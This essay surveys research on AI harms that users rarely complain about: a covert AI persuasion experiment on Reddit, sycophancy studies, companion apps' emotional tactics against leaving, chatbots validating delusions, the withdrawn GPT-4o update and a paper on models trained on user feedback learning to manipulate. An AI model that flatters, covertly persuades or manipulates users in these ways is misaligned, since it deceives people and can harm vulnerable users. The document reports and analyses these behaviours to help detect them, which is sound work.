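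A practical test is to cross out everything in the complaint about how the person or device looks, sounds or moves. If the rest describes something the person or device did, such as following someone, recording her or using what she had said in confidence, there is conduct to investigate. If nothing remains, the investigator can ask the person who complained whether anything happened, and should be prepared for the answer to be no.

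## Looking for harm that does not feel creepy

When people find a harmless AI system creepy, they complain, so the company can investigate and find that nothing was wrong. Harm that doesn't feel creepy is harder to count because nobody complains about it.

There are two main reasons why an AI system might harm people without creeping them out. They may see nothing, because someone has hidden what the system is doing or that it is there at all. Or they may see what it does and like it. (Unease that fades with exposure, as it may have done with tracking apps, is different, because those users felt something at first.)

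### The strangers on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich provided an unusually clear case of people not noticing AI. They ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view shifts can award the commenter a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

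*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. For the personalised replies, a language model first used the poster's last 100 posts and comments to covertly infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked replies for harmful content.

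| Who wrote the reply | What the writer had to go on | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | The post and the guesses about its author | 18% |
| AI, generic | The post | 17% |
| AI, community style | The post, plus training on comments that had won deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary members | Whatever they knew | 3% |

The 3% figure makes the AI look better by comparison, because it includes every careless one-line comment, while each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. The team also dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone had deleted them. If people tend to delete their posts when a discussion goes badly, the AI's success rates are too high. But the AI was clearly good at this, since its personalised replies did better than about 98% of the forum's most successful members.

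The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that there were 1,783 comments. All of them broke the forum's rule against AI comments. According to the team, users never raised concerns that AI might have written them, though some readers may have had doubts that they kept to themselves.

The alarm came at the end of April 2025, when the moderators told members that AI had written some of the comments they had been reading. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and that their announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

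### What was wrong with the experiment?

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) sets out several objections from critics. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A reader who changed her mind because a supposed rape victim disagreed with her was relying on invented testimony. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they were arguing with each other.

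The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said they couldn't have done the study if they had disclosed the AI. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone. That would have been much better for the members, but a downloaded copy can't show whether a real author changes their mind. The stronger complaint is that the researchers never asked the moderators, who say they are happy to help with research. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks "minimal" and declined to block publication.

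The experiment clearly violated norms, but it's harder to say how much harm it did. Someone who changes his mind about teachers' pay after reading a good argument isn't worse off, whoever wrote it. But an invented life story misleads the people who believe it, and the forum lost some of the trust it depends on. That loss came from the deception rather than the announcement, because members had already been trusting fake people for months.

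### How much does personalising add?

The difference between 18% and 17% is too small to be meaningful with 478 posts, so it is not evidence that the AI was persuasive because it had profiled its readers.

A much larger study found that personalising helps, but only slightly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers tried three ways of personalising:

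- They added the person's initial opinion, and the reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained the model on conversations labelled with people's opinions, demographics and politics.
- They used a second model, trained on the same kinds of personal data, to choose the most persuasive reply.

Personalising moved people by an extra 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising in any of the studies added more than one point. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Asking for facts therefore added 2.26 points, about five times as much as personalising.

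Many of the facts were wrong, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A feeling of creepiness is unlikely to warn people about this, because they tend to feel it when a system seems to know too much about them. A stream of confident claims about housing policy doesn't give them that impression, and few readers can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation.

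The study didn't test persuasion based on richer data, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect there. Its models had a few facts about each person, whereas a chatbot may hold months of notes that the user never asked it to keep, and might be able to tell when she is lonely or short of money.

AI persuasion is a serious concern even without personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against elite debaters, four of them world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. It also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with the public. Covert operations, unlike the Zurich team, don't plan to tell people afterwards.

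### A chatbot that takes your side

Complaints about creepiness are unlikely to reveal harm that people like. Suppose the woman whose chatbot guessed at her separation tells it that she left her former partner to sort out the lease alone, and asks whether that was wrong. If it replies that she did what was right for her, she is unlikely to report the reply as creepy.

Replies like this are common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. The models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. They also sided with the writer 51% of the time in 2,000 cases where members of another Reddit forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

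The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In a third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot that did one or the other. All participants rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

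| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People rated replies from the version that did this to them 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted that version more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. The researchers didn't ask about creepiness, but people who trust a chatbot and plan to come back have little reason to complain about it. Training on users' approval can make the problem worse, as it did with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

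Participants were also equally likely to call the flattering and the critical AI objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). This may be because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, the reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", and went on to say that he wanted to understand the relationship. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says people know that chatbots flatter them but not that the flattery makes them more self-centred.

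Labelling the reply didn't help either. In the second experiment, people trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it changed their judgment just as much. So if the Zurich team had labelled its comments, readers could have objected or scrolled past, but those who read on might have been just as easy to persuade.

### Flattery compared with what?

The biggest weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, one version in the live chat was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 0.49 could therefore come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. The researchers say they left out a neutral version because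 people often read neutral replies as agreement.

It also isn't clear that a less apologetic user is always worse off. Other people had judged the user to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had heard the other side in the live chat, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

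By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The difference was 0.13 points out of 7, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

This effect is small, and it wasn't one of the study's main outcomes, three of which, including intellectual humility, showed no significant change. If the satisfaction ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the flattering group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. No user could detect that in her own life, because if dinner with her sister seems a little dull, she can't know that it would have been slightly nicer had she used another chatbot.

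In a separate study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the flattering AI didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than one with the neutral AI. This suggests that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from their critical chatbot. But the two teams measured different things, so the next step is to ask people how willing they are to apologise after flattering, neutral and critical replies.

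Another 500 participants tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Those participants tended to say that it understood them best.

Feeling understood may also lead people to reveal more. In the five-day DeepMind trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants' sense of closeness to the chatbot and the amount they disclosed rose together, though the researchers don't claim that one caused the other. If closeness does lead people to disclose more, the users whom a leak would harm most would be among those who felt most at ease.

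### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A study of companion apps lets us directly compare manipulation that is unpleasant with manipulation that isn't. These apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, and many earn more when people stay longer.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user, chat briefly with six popular apps and say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never did this.

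The researchers then copied the tactics. They had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Negative responses | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
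|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | Not counted | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 4.1% | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 32.6% | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 10.9% | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 6.4% | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 20.8% | 70 |

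All five tactics worked, but people reacted to them very differently. The grabbed arm and the pleading provoked a backlash on every measure, including whether people would warn others and whether they thought the company deserved to be sued. One participant answered Jessie with "Sorry that's a little creepy". The promise of one more thing kept people longest and provoked no significant backlash on any measure. "You're leaving already?" provoked almost as little, though people held the company somewhat more liable.

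The count of negative responses probably understates the difference. For each tactic, the researchers read 50 conversations, all with people who had sent Jessie another message, so the count leaves out anyone who was disgusted enough to leave immediately.

When asked, participants rated even "one more thing" as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't mind it enough to quit or complain. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the line were more curious than those who received an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more.

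An extra 82 seconds is hardly a serious harm. It might become one for a lonely teenager who hears the same line every night at bedtime, but the experiments covered only one conversation, so they can't show whether the trick keeps working.

They do show what could go wrong if a company relies on complaints. It would remove the grabbed arm and the pleading, keep "one more thing", and report that complaints had fallen, while the app would still use the tactic that held people longest.

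Politeness may hide some of the rest. Of the people who kept talking after Jessie grabbed their arm, 43.5% replied courteously, and one suggested meeting again after eight that evening.

### When a chatbot feeds a delusion

In the most serious cases, users have felt both comfort and alarm, but the alarm was often about something other than the chatbot.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* is about Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles. One evening in April 2025 she went to a beach to meet Aven, a soulmate she had come to believe in through conversations with ChatGPT. She had been looking forward to the date, but nobody came, and she remembers "flipping out".

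Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, had more doubts. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He was frightened enough to warn the authorities. He also asked ChatGPT dozens of times whether any of this was real, and it kept assuring him that it was. He began to give up the belief after he described the idea to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

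Brooks's suspicion was correct, but he asked the wrong source about it. If he had called anything creepy in the second week, it would probably have been the state of the world's encryption.

*The New York Times* obtained and analysed Brooks's transcript, so we know what ChatGPT wrote and how he answered. Brooks has since sued OpenAI, claiming that its product was defective and caused his breakdown. Those claims are allegations unless a court accepts them.

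The same distinction matters even more where someone has died. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. He had posted videos of conversations in which ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and went along with his belief that people were plotting against him. The deaths and the videos are documented, but it is an allegation, made in a lawsuit by his mother's estate, that the chatbot deepened his delusions and turned them against her. He already had a history of mental illness, and we can't tell from the transcripts alone what he would have done without ChatGPT.

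If the allegation is true, the person who most needed to report the danger wasn't part of the conversation. Flattery creates a much milder version of this problem, because the friend who never gets an apology has no reason to suspect a chatbot. A company that relies only on reports from its users won't hear from either person.

These cases also can't show how common such delusions are. Journalists and lawyers find the worst ones, and people who are still deluded don't usually describe themselves that way. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a sample of conversations not chosen for being alarming.

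### Which test for which harm?

Some tests don't need anyone to complain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, put about 3,000 test cases to 13 models, with and without information about a user. The researchers drew some of the user profiles from real Reddit posts and made up the others. They looked for three faults, and on average all three became considerably worse when the models had personal information:

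- The model mentions personal details that have nothing to do with the question.
- It leaves out options that would be useful to this user.
- It agrees with the user too readily.

Users could complain about the first, which happened to the woman who asked for quick dinners. They would probably enjoy the third. They can't see the second, because each user sees only her own list. If a chatbot suggests retraining as an engineer to men but never to women, the women won't notice that anything is missing. The researchers found the gaps by asking the same 100 questions with 50 different user profiles and comparing the answers.

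The harms in this section need different tests:

| What happens | Would users call it creepy? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot announces a private inference | Quite possibly | Complaints, then the stored notes |
| A companion app begs or threatens | Some would | Complaints, or scripted goodbyes |
| A companion app dangles "one more thing" | Rarely | Scripted goodbyes and data on how long people stay |
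| Undisclosed AI accounts argue with people | Only once they find out | The platform's records of who runs each account |
| A chatbot leaves out options for some users | No | The same questions asked by different invented users |
| Flattery makes people less willing to apologise | No, they tend to like it | A controlled trial with a neutral chatbot |
| A chatbot feeds a delusion | Often not until it collapses | Conversation logs, and reports from family and friends |

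An audit with invented users is cheap and can be run before a product is released, but it shows only what the system does, not whether anyone is worse off as a result. Logs show what happened to real people, but someone has to read very private conversations, so a company should limit who sees them and what reviewers look for.

A controlled trial is the best way to find out whether a chatbot causes a harm, but a small trial can miss the harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the drop in social satisfaction, researchers would need about 400 people in each group. For an effect as large as the extra time that "one more thing" produced, they would need fewer than 20 per group. If a company tests a flattering chatbot on 50 people and finds no harm, the result is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot is harmless.

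Participants in a trial also have to agree to it. If a company secretly gave half its customers a more flattering chatbot to study the effect on their friendships, it would be doing much the same thing as the Zurich researchers, except that its customers had never asked anyone to change their minds.

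## Weighing reports and deciding what to change

Audits and trials take time, so a company has to decide how seriously to take each complaint before it knows whether anything went wrong. If it has rough estimates of the base rate, hit rate and false alarm rate, it can work out how likely a violation is given a complaint.

### What one complaint is worth

This example uses invented figures. Suppose a chatbot can make 10,000 kinds of personal remark, such as mentioning a change in someone's family in a reply about food, and 2% of them break a norm. The company shows each kind to one user. Users complain about 30% of the remarks that break a norm and 3% of those that don't.

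| | Breaks a norm | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 60 | 294 | 354 |
| No complaint | 140 | 9,506 | 9,646 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 354 complaints, 60 are about real violations. A complaint therefore raises the probability of a violation from 2% to about 17%, but five out of six complaints are about proper remarks.

A 17% chance of a violation may be enough to justify reading a log, even though it is too low to justify withdrawing a feature. If a check costs $50 in staff time and would prevent a violation that does $1,000 of harm, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that violation is above 5%.

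Suppose the violations are mostly covert, so users complain about only 5% of them. There would be 10 complaints about violations and still 294 about proper remarks, so a complaint would raise the probability of a violation only to about 3%. By its own rule, the company should then stop checking individual complaints, even though it is breaking norms as often as before. It needs another way to find these violations, such as an audit.

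The absence of a complaint is also weak evidence. With the 30% hit rate, 140 of the 9,646 remarks that drew no complaint broke a norm, so silence lowers the probability that a remark broke a norm only from 2% to about 1.5%. Silence from many users is more reassuring, but only if they could have noticed the problem. If ten users receive the same kind of remark and none complains, the probability falls below 0.1% with a 30% hit rate, but only to 1.6% with a 5% hit rate.

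### Two complaints, or one complaint twice

Suppose a second user gets the same kind of remark and also complains, without having heard about the first complaint. After the first complaint, the odds of a violation were 60 to 294. A complaint is 10 times as likely if there was a violation (30%) as if there wasn't (3%), so the second complaint raises the odds to 600 to 294, or a probability of about 67%.

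This works only if the company showed the remark to two users and both complained. If 100 users had seen it, a proper remark would have drawn about three complaints and a violation about 30, so two complaints would suggest that nothing was wrong. Companies with popular products need to be especially careful to consider how many users saw a remark. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had complained about something harmless, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints.

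The second complaint also has to be independent of the first. If the second user complained only because she had read the first user's viral post, she would have complained whether or not the remark broke a norm, so the probability would stay at 17%, even if a thousand others complained for the same reason.

Some people who read a viral post check its claim for themselves, though. After reading that Snapchat's My AI had denied knowing a user's location, for example, someone could have asked it for the nearest restaurant. If they posted the result, they added new evidence. An investigator should therefore ask people who complain whether they experienced the problem themselves and whether they had already read about it. Complaints made before the post went viral are particularly valuable.

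### The father in the Target store

The best-known story about a creepy inference shows how one report can seem like thousands. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, built a model to find pregnant customers. Pole looked for changes in what women bought after they had joined Target's baby-shower registry and given their due dates. For example, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. Pole then used about 25 products to give every regular female shopper a pregnancy score, and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

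About a year later, according to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target store near Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that Target had sent to his daughter, who was still in high school. He asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, and when he rang a few days later to apologise again, the father apologised to him instead, because his daughter was due in August.

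*Forbes* retold the story under a headline claiming that Target knew about the pregnancy before the girl's father did, and the story spread through newspapers, radio and television. But all these versions come from one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccurate information, but wouldn't say which ones.

Even if the conversation happened, it doesn't show that the model had identified the daughter. The AI Incident Database's *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father* (2020) points out that Target could have sent maternity coupons at random and still reached some pregnant teenagers with unsuspecting fathers. If a shop sends baby coupons to a million households, and one in 10,000 (another invented figure) includes a pregnant teenager whose father doesn't know, the coupons will reach 100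 such households. Harford's *Big Data* (2014) quotes the data analyst Kaiser Fung on the missing evidence, which is all the women who received such coupons and weren't pregnant.

Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole presented the model in 2010, also thinks the famous version is very likely wrong. One of his reasons, reported in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014), is that Target mixed its baby offers with unrelated ones, so its mailings shouldn't have caught a father's attention. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Duhigg doesn't say exactly when the mixing began, and it may have been after the father's visit.

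None of these doubts affects the main charge against Target, that it was inferring pregnancies. Pole had described the project on stage, in a talk that was recorded on video. Siegel remembers looking around the room for a reaction when Pole described it and seeing none. The audience worked with such models, and Siegel admits that he had almost forgotten about the privacy question himself by the time Duhigg interviewed him. A company that asks only its own data analysts whether a feature seems creepy may likewise hear no objections.

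### Details that make a complaint stronger

Baby coupons are weak evidence of a pregnancy prediction because so many people get them. Similarly, a chatbot that tells a user she must be tired could be right by luck, but it would be much less likely to guess that she had recently separated. A complaint that includes a specific, uncommon fact is therefore stronger evidence than a complaint that the chatbot "knows things".

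Suppose that in the invented example, half of the 60 complaints about violations name such a fact, but only 5% of the 294 complaints about proper remarks do. That gives 30 detailed complaints about violations and about 15 about proper remarks, so a complaint with this detail has a 67% chance of being about a violation. The detail raises the chance as much as a second independent complaint would. For the vaguer complaints, the chance falls to about 10%.

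It also helps if the company can reproduce the output, because this rules out a faked screenshot or a faulty memory. But this doesn't show that the output was improper, since a proper remark can be just as easy to reproduce.

The lack of a known source for the fact is more informative, but the user can't establish it alone because she may have forgotten what she typed in March. If the company searches her messages, the stored notes and the app's permissions and can't explain the remark, it may have a data source it didn't know about. If the search finds a source, seeing it can help her too. In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, ChatGPT users used the messages behind each inference to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up.

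### When testers said GPT-4o felt "off"

Some warnings contain almost no detail but come from people with a lot of experience. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

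Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between the testers' impressions and its numbers. It relied on the numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

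Users' approval was part of the problem because the update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and those ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. When it then asked whether users liked the result, it was partly measuring the approval it had trained the model to get.

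In this case, a vague feeling picked up a real fault that other measures missed, but one case can't show how often that happens. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it didn't report how many of the others had also felt off to someone. If testers say this about every update, the company can't use it to tell which ones are faulty. We also know about this warning because the release went badly, and companies rarely publish explanations of hunches that came to nothing.

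The testers also differed from the people who usually send in complaints, because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave and had compared many versions of it. Ordinary users tended to like the update, while the testers said it was "off", which isn't the same as creepy.

Their unease may also have been more specific than it seemed. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. A company can test for both faults. When an experienced tester says something feels off, the company should ask for the conversations that caused the feeling and turn them into a test before the release.

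OpenAI has since said that it will block releases on the basis of such impressions, even when other measures look good. This is sensible if a delay does little harm and a bad release reaches hundreds of millions of people. It would be better still if the company recorded every such warning before each release and what happened afterwards. After 20 or 30 releases, it would have a rough idea of its testers' hit rate and false alarm rate.

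### Explaining a chatbot without changing it

Once a company has found a problem, it can remove the cause or only the creepy feeling. An explanation may remove the feeling but leave the cause in place.

For *Transparency Enhances Positive Perceptions of Social Artificial Intelligence*, Xu, Bradford and Garg (2023) recruited 914 Americans online and showed them three text conversations between a user called Casey and someone or something called Neo. The researchers had based the conversations on their own chats with two companion apps. In one conversation, Neo tells Casey, "I can see what you see. I'm always with you."

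They told 181 randomly chosen people that Neo was a human friend, and the other 733 that it was a chatbot. About half of the chatbot group also read an explanation that Neo had learned to imitate conversation from a huge amount of text and stored facts such as a user's hobbies to personalise its replies, but didn't record sensitive information or collect the phone's location. Everyone then rated Neo from 1 to 4 on seven statements about creepiness.

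The explanation lowered the average rating from 2.63 to 2.46 for people who read that Neo was Casey's "AI friend", and from 2.63 to 2.56 for those who read that it was an app. The overall effect was statistically significant but accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. People had clearly taken in the explanation, because those who read it rated their own understanding of the chatbot at nearly 17 out of 20, compared with about 15 for those who hadn't.

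People who thought Neo was human gave an average rating of 2.65, almost the same as those who read about a chatbot without an explanation. This suggests that much of the creepiness came from what Neo wrote. A company with a chatbot like this should check whether the app can access the camera and, if it can't, stop the chatbot from claiming to see through its users' eyes. That would remove a false statement and probably some of the unease.

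The experiment can't show which part of the explanation helped. People may have felt better because they understood the technology, or because they had read that Neo didn't collect sensitive information. The second reason seems quite likely, since two of the seven statements were about Neo stalking Casey's information and watching Casey.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that knowledge calms people. Participants who said they were more familiar with AI terms tended to find Neo creepier (a correlation of 0.57). However, they also said they liked Neo more and rated it as more socially intelligent, so some of them may have just agreed with everything.

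More importantly, Neo didn't exist, so the assurances about its data couldn't be true or false. Users of a real chatbot that recorded their medical details might feel just as reassured by the same text. Companies should still explain their chatbots, because users need accurate information to decide what to type. But as with the hotel chatbots that disclosed they were AI, the fact that users feel calmer doesn't mean the product is better.

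### The lawn mower next to the diapers

Target reportedly went further and hid what it was doing. After someone at the company asked how women would react, the marketing department sent different mailings to a small random sample from Pole's list. An executive told Duhigg that some women reacted badly, so Target started putting baby offers next to things a pregnant woman would never buy, such as a lawn mower. The executive said "as long as a pregnant woman thinks she hasn't been spied on", she would use the coupons.

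In Harford, Fung offers a more innocent explanation, which is that Target knew many of the women on its list weren't pregnant and a booklet full of baby products would have been wasted on them. Both explanations could be true. The executive's account is more direct evidence of Target's motive, but the executive is anonymous and Target disputed Duhigg's reporting in general terms.

Whatever the motive, a pregnant woman who received the mixed booklet had less reason to suspect anything, though Target still had her score and used it to sell to her. If inferring her pregnancy broke a norm, including the lawn mower helped hide the violation from her.

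A chatbot company could do the same by telling its model to use a private conclusion about a user but never mention it. This goes beyond the tact of the chatbot in the DeepMind trial if the user never stated the fact and wouldn't want the company to use it. Some people would also find the unmentioned use creepier if they knew about it. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues was less bothered by recommendations he could see than by a chatbot that changed how it talked to him.

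### How a complaints target can ruin the alarm

Companies like to set targets, and fewer complaints sounds like a good one. The invented example shows what can go wrong. The company starts with 200 violations among its 10,000 kinds of remark, and then has three options:

| What the company does | Violations left | Complaints | Chance that a complaint is about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 354 | 17% |
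| Stops half of the violations | 100 | 327 | 9% |
| Stops all of them | 0 | 300 | 0% |
| Hides them, so the hit rate falls to 5% | 200 | 304 | 3% |

Hiding the violations reduces complaints more than stopping half of them, and almost as much as stopping them all. It is probably cheaper too, so a manager with a bonus for reducing complaints would have a strong reason to choose it. The manager could do this without meaning any harm, by testing several versions of a greeting and keeping the one that drew the fewest complaints.

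The damage lasts beyond the first bonus. The chance that a complaint reflects a violation has fallen from 17% to 3%, so investigators who rely on these rates will pay less attention to complaints. If someone later makes the violations worse without making them more visible, the company is unlikely to find out.

Automated training could lead to the same result without any manager choosing it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to behave harmfully towards particular users. It also notes that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. These cases are few, and the platforms may also attract more vulnerable people, but the cases and the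 GPT-4o update together are a good reason for caution.

The company can keep complaints informative by using them to find cases to investigate and judging its staff on something else, such as the number of violations in a random sample of conversations. With users' consent, researchers could also add a few remarks that independent reviewers consider improper and measure the share of users who object. If that share falls from 30% to 5% between tests, the company will know that fewer complaints don't mean fewer violations.

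### Matching the response to the cause

Most chatbot users have a few blunt controls, such as turning memory off. Monteiro and colleagues found that people wanted different remedies for different problems. Some wanted to correct wrong inferences, and one wanted to tell the chatbot, "I only asked you one time." Others accepted that an inference was right but wanted to limit who could use it or have it expire when the task was over.

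Their participants also wanted a say before other companies received an inference or acted on it. But Monteiro and colleagues warn that approving every action could become an intolerable burden. People who see 30 requests a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about new recipients and new purposes.

| What the investigation finds | Response | What this could involve |
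|---|---|---|
| A note, inference or statement is wrong | Correct | Fix it, along with anything derived from it, and tell the user |
| An inference is right, but private or no longer needed | Restrict | Keep it out of unrelated conversations, or let it expire |
| The use is proper, but the user couldn't tell where the information came from | Disclose | Show her the message or setting behind it |
| Another company wants the information, or the purpose is new | Ask consent | Name the recipient and the purpose, and make it easy to refuse |
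| The practice is harmful, or users would reject it if they understood it | Stop | End the practice itself, including any covert version |
| It was a coincidence, or the user had knowingly agreed to it | Leave alone | Explain what happened and keep the record in case others report the same thing |

Some cases need more than one response. For the woman whose chatbot guessed at her separation, the company should show her the note about the lease and keep conclusions about her family out of replies about dinner. If the company finds that the system regularly draws such conclusions from weak evidence, it should stop the system from doing so for everyone.

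To check that the change worked, the company should repeat the test that found the problem, using a copy of her old notes. The company has fixed only the greeting if the replies no longer mention a separation but the model still receives the note "newly separated".
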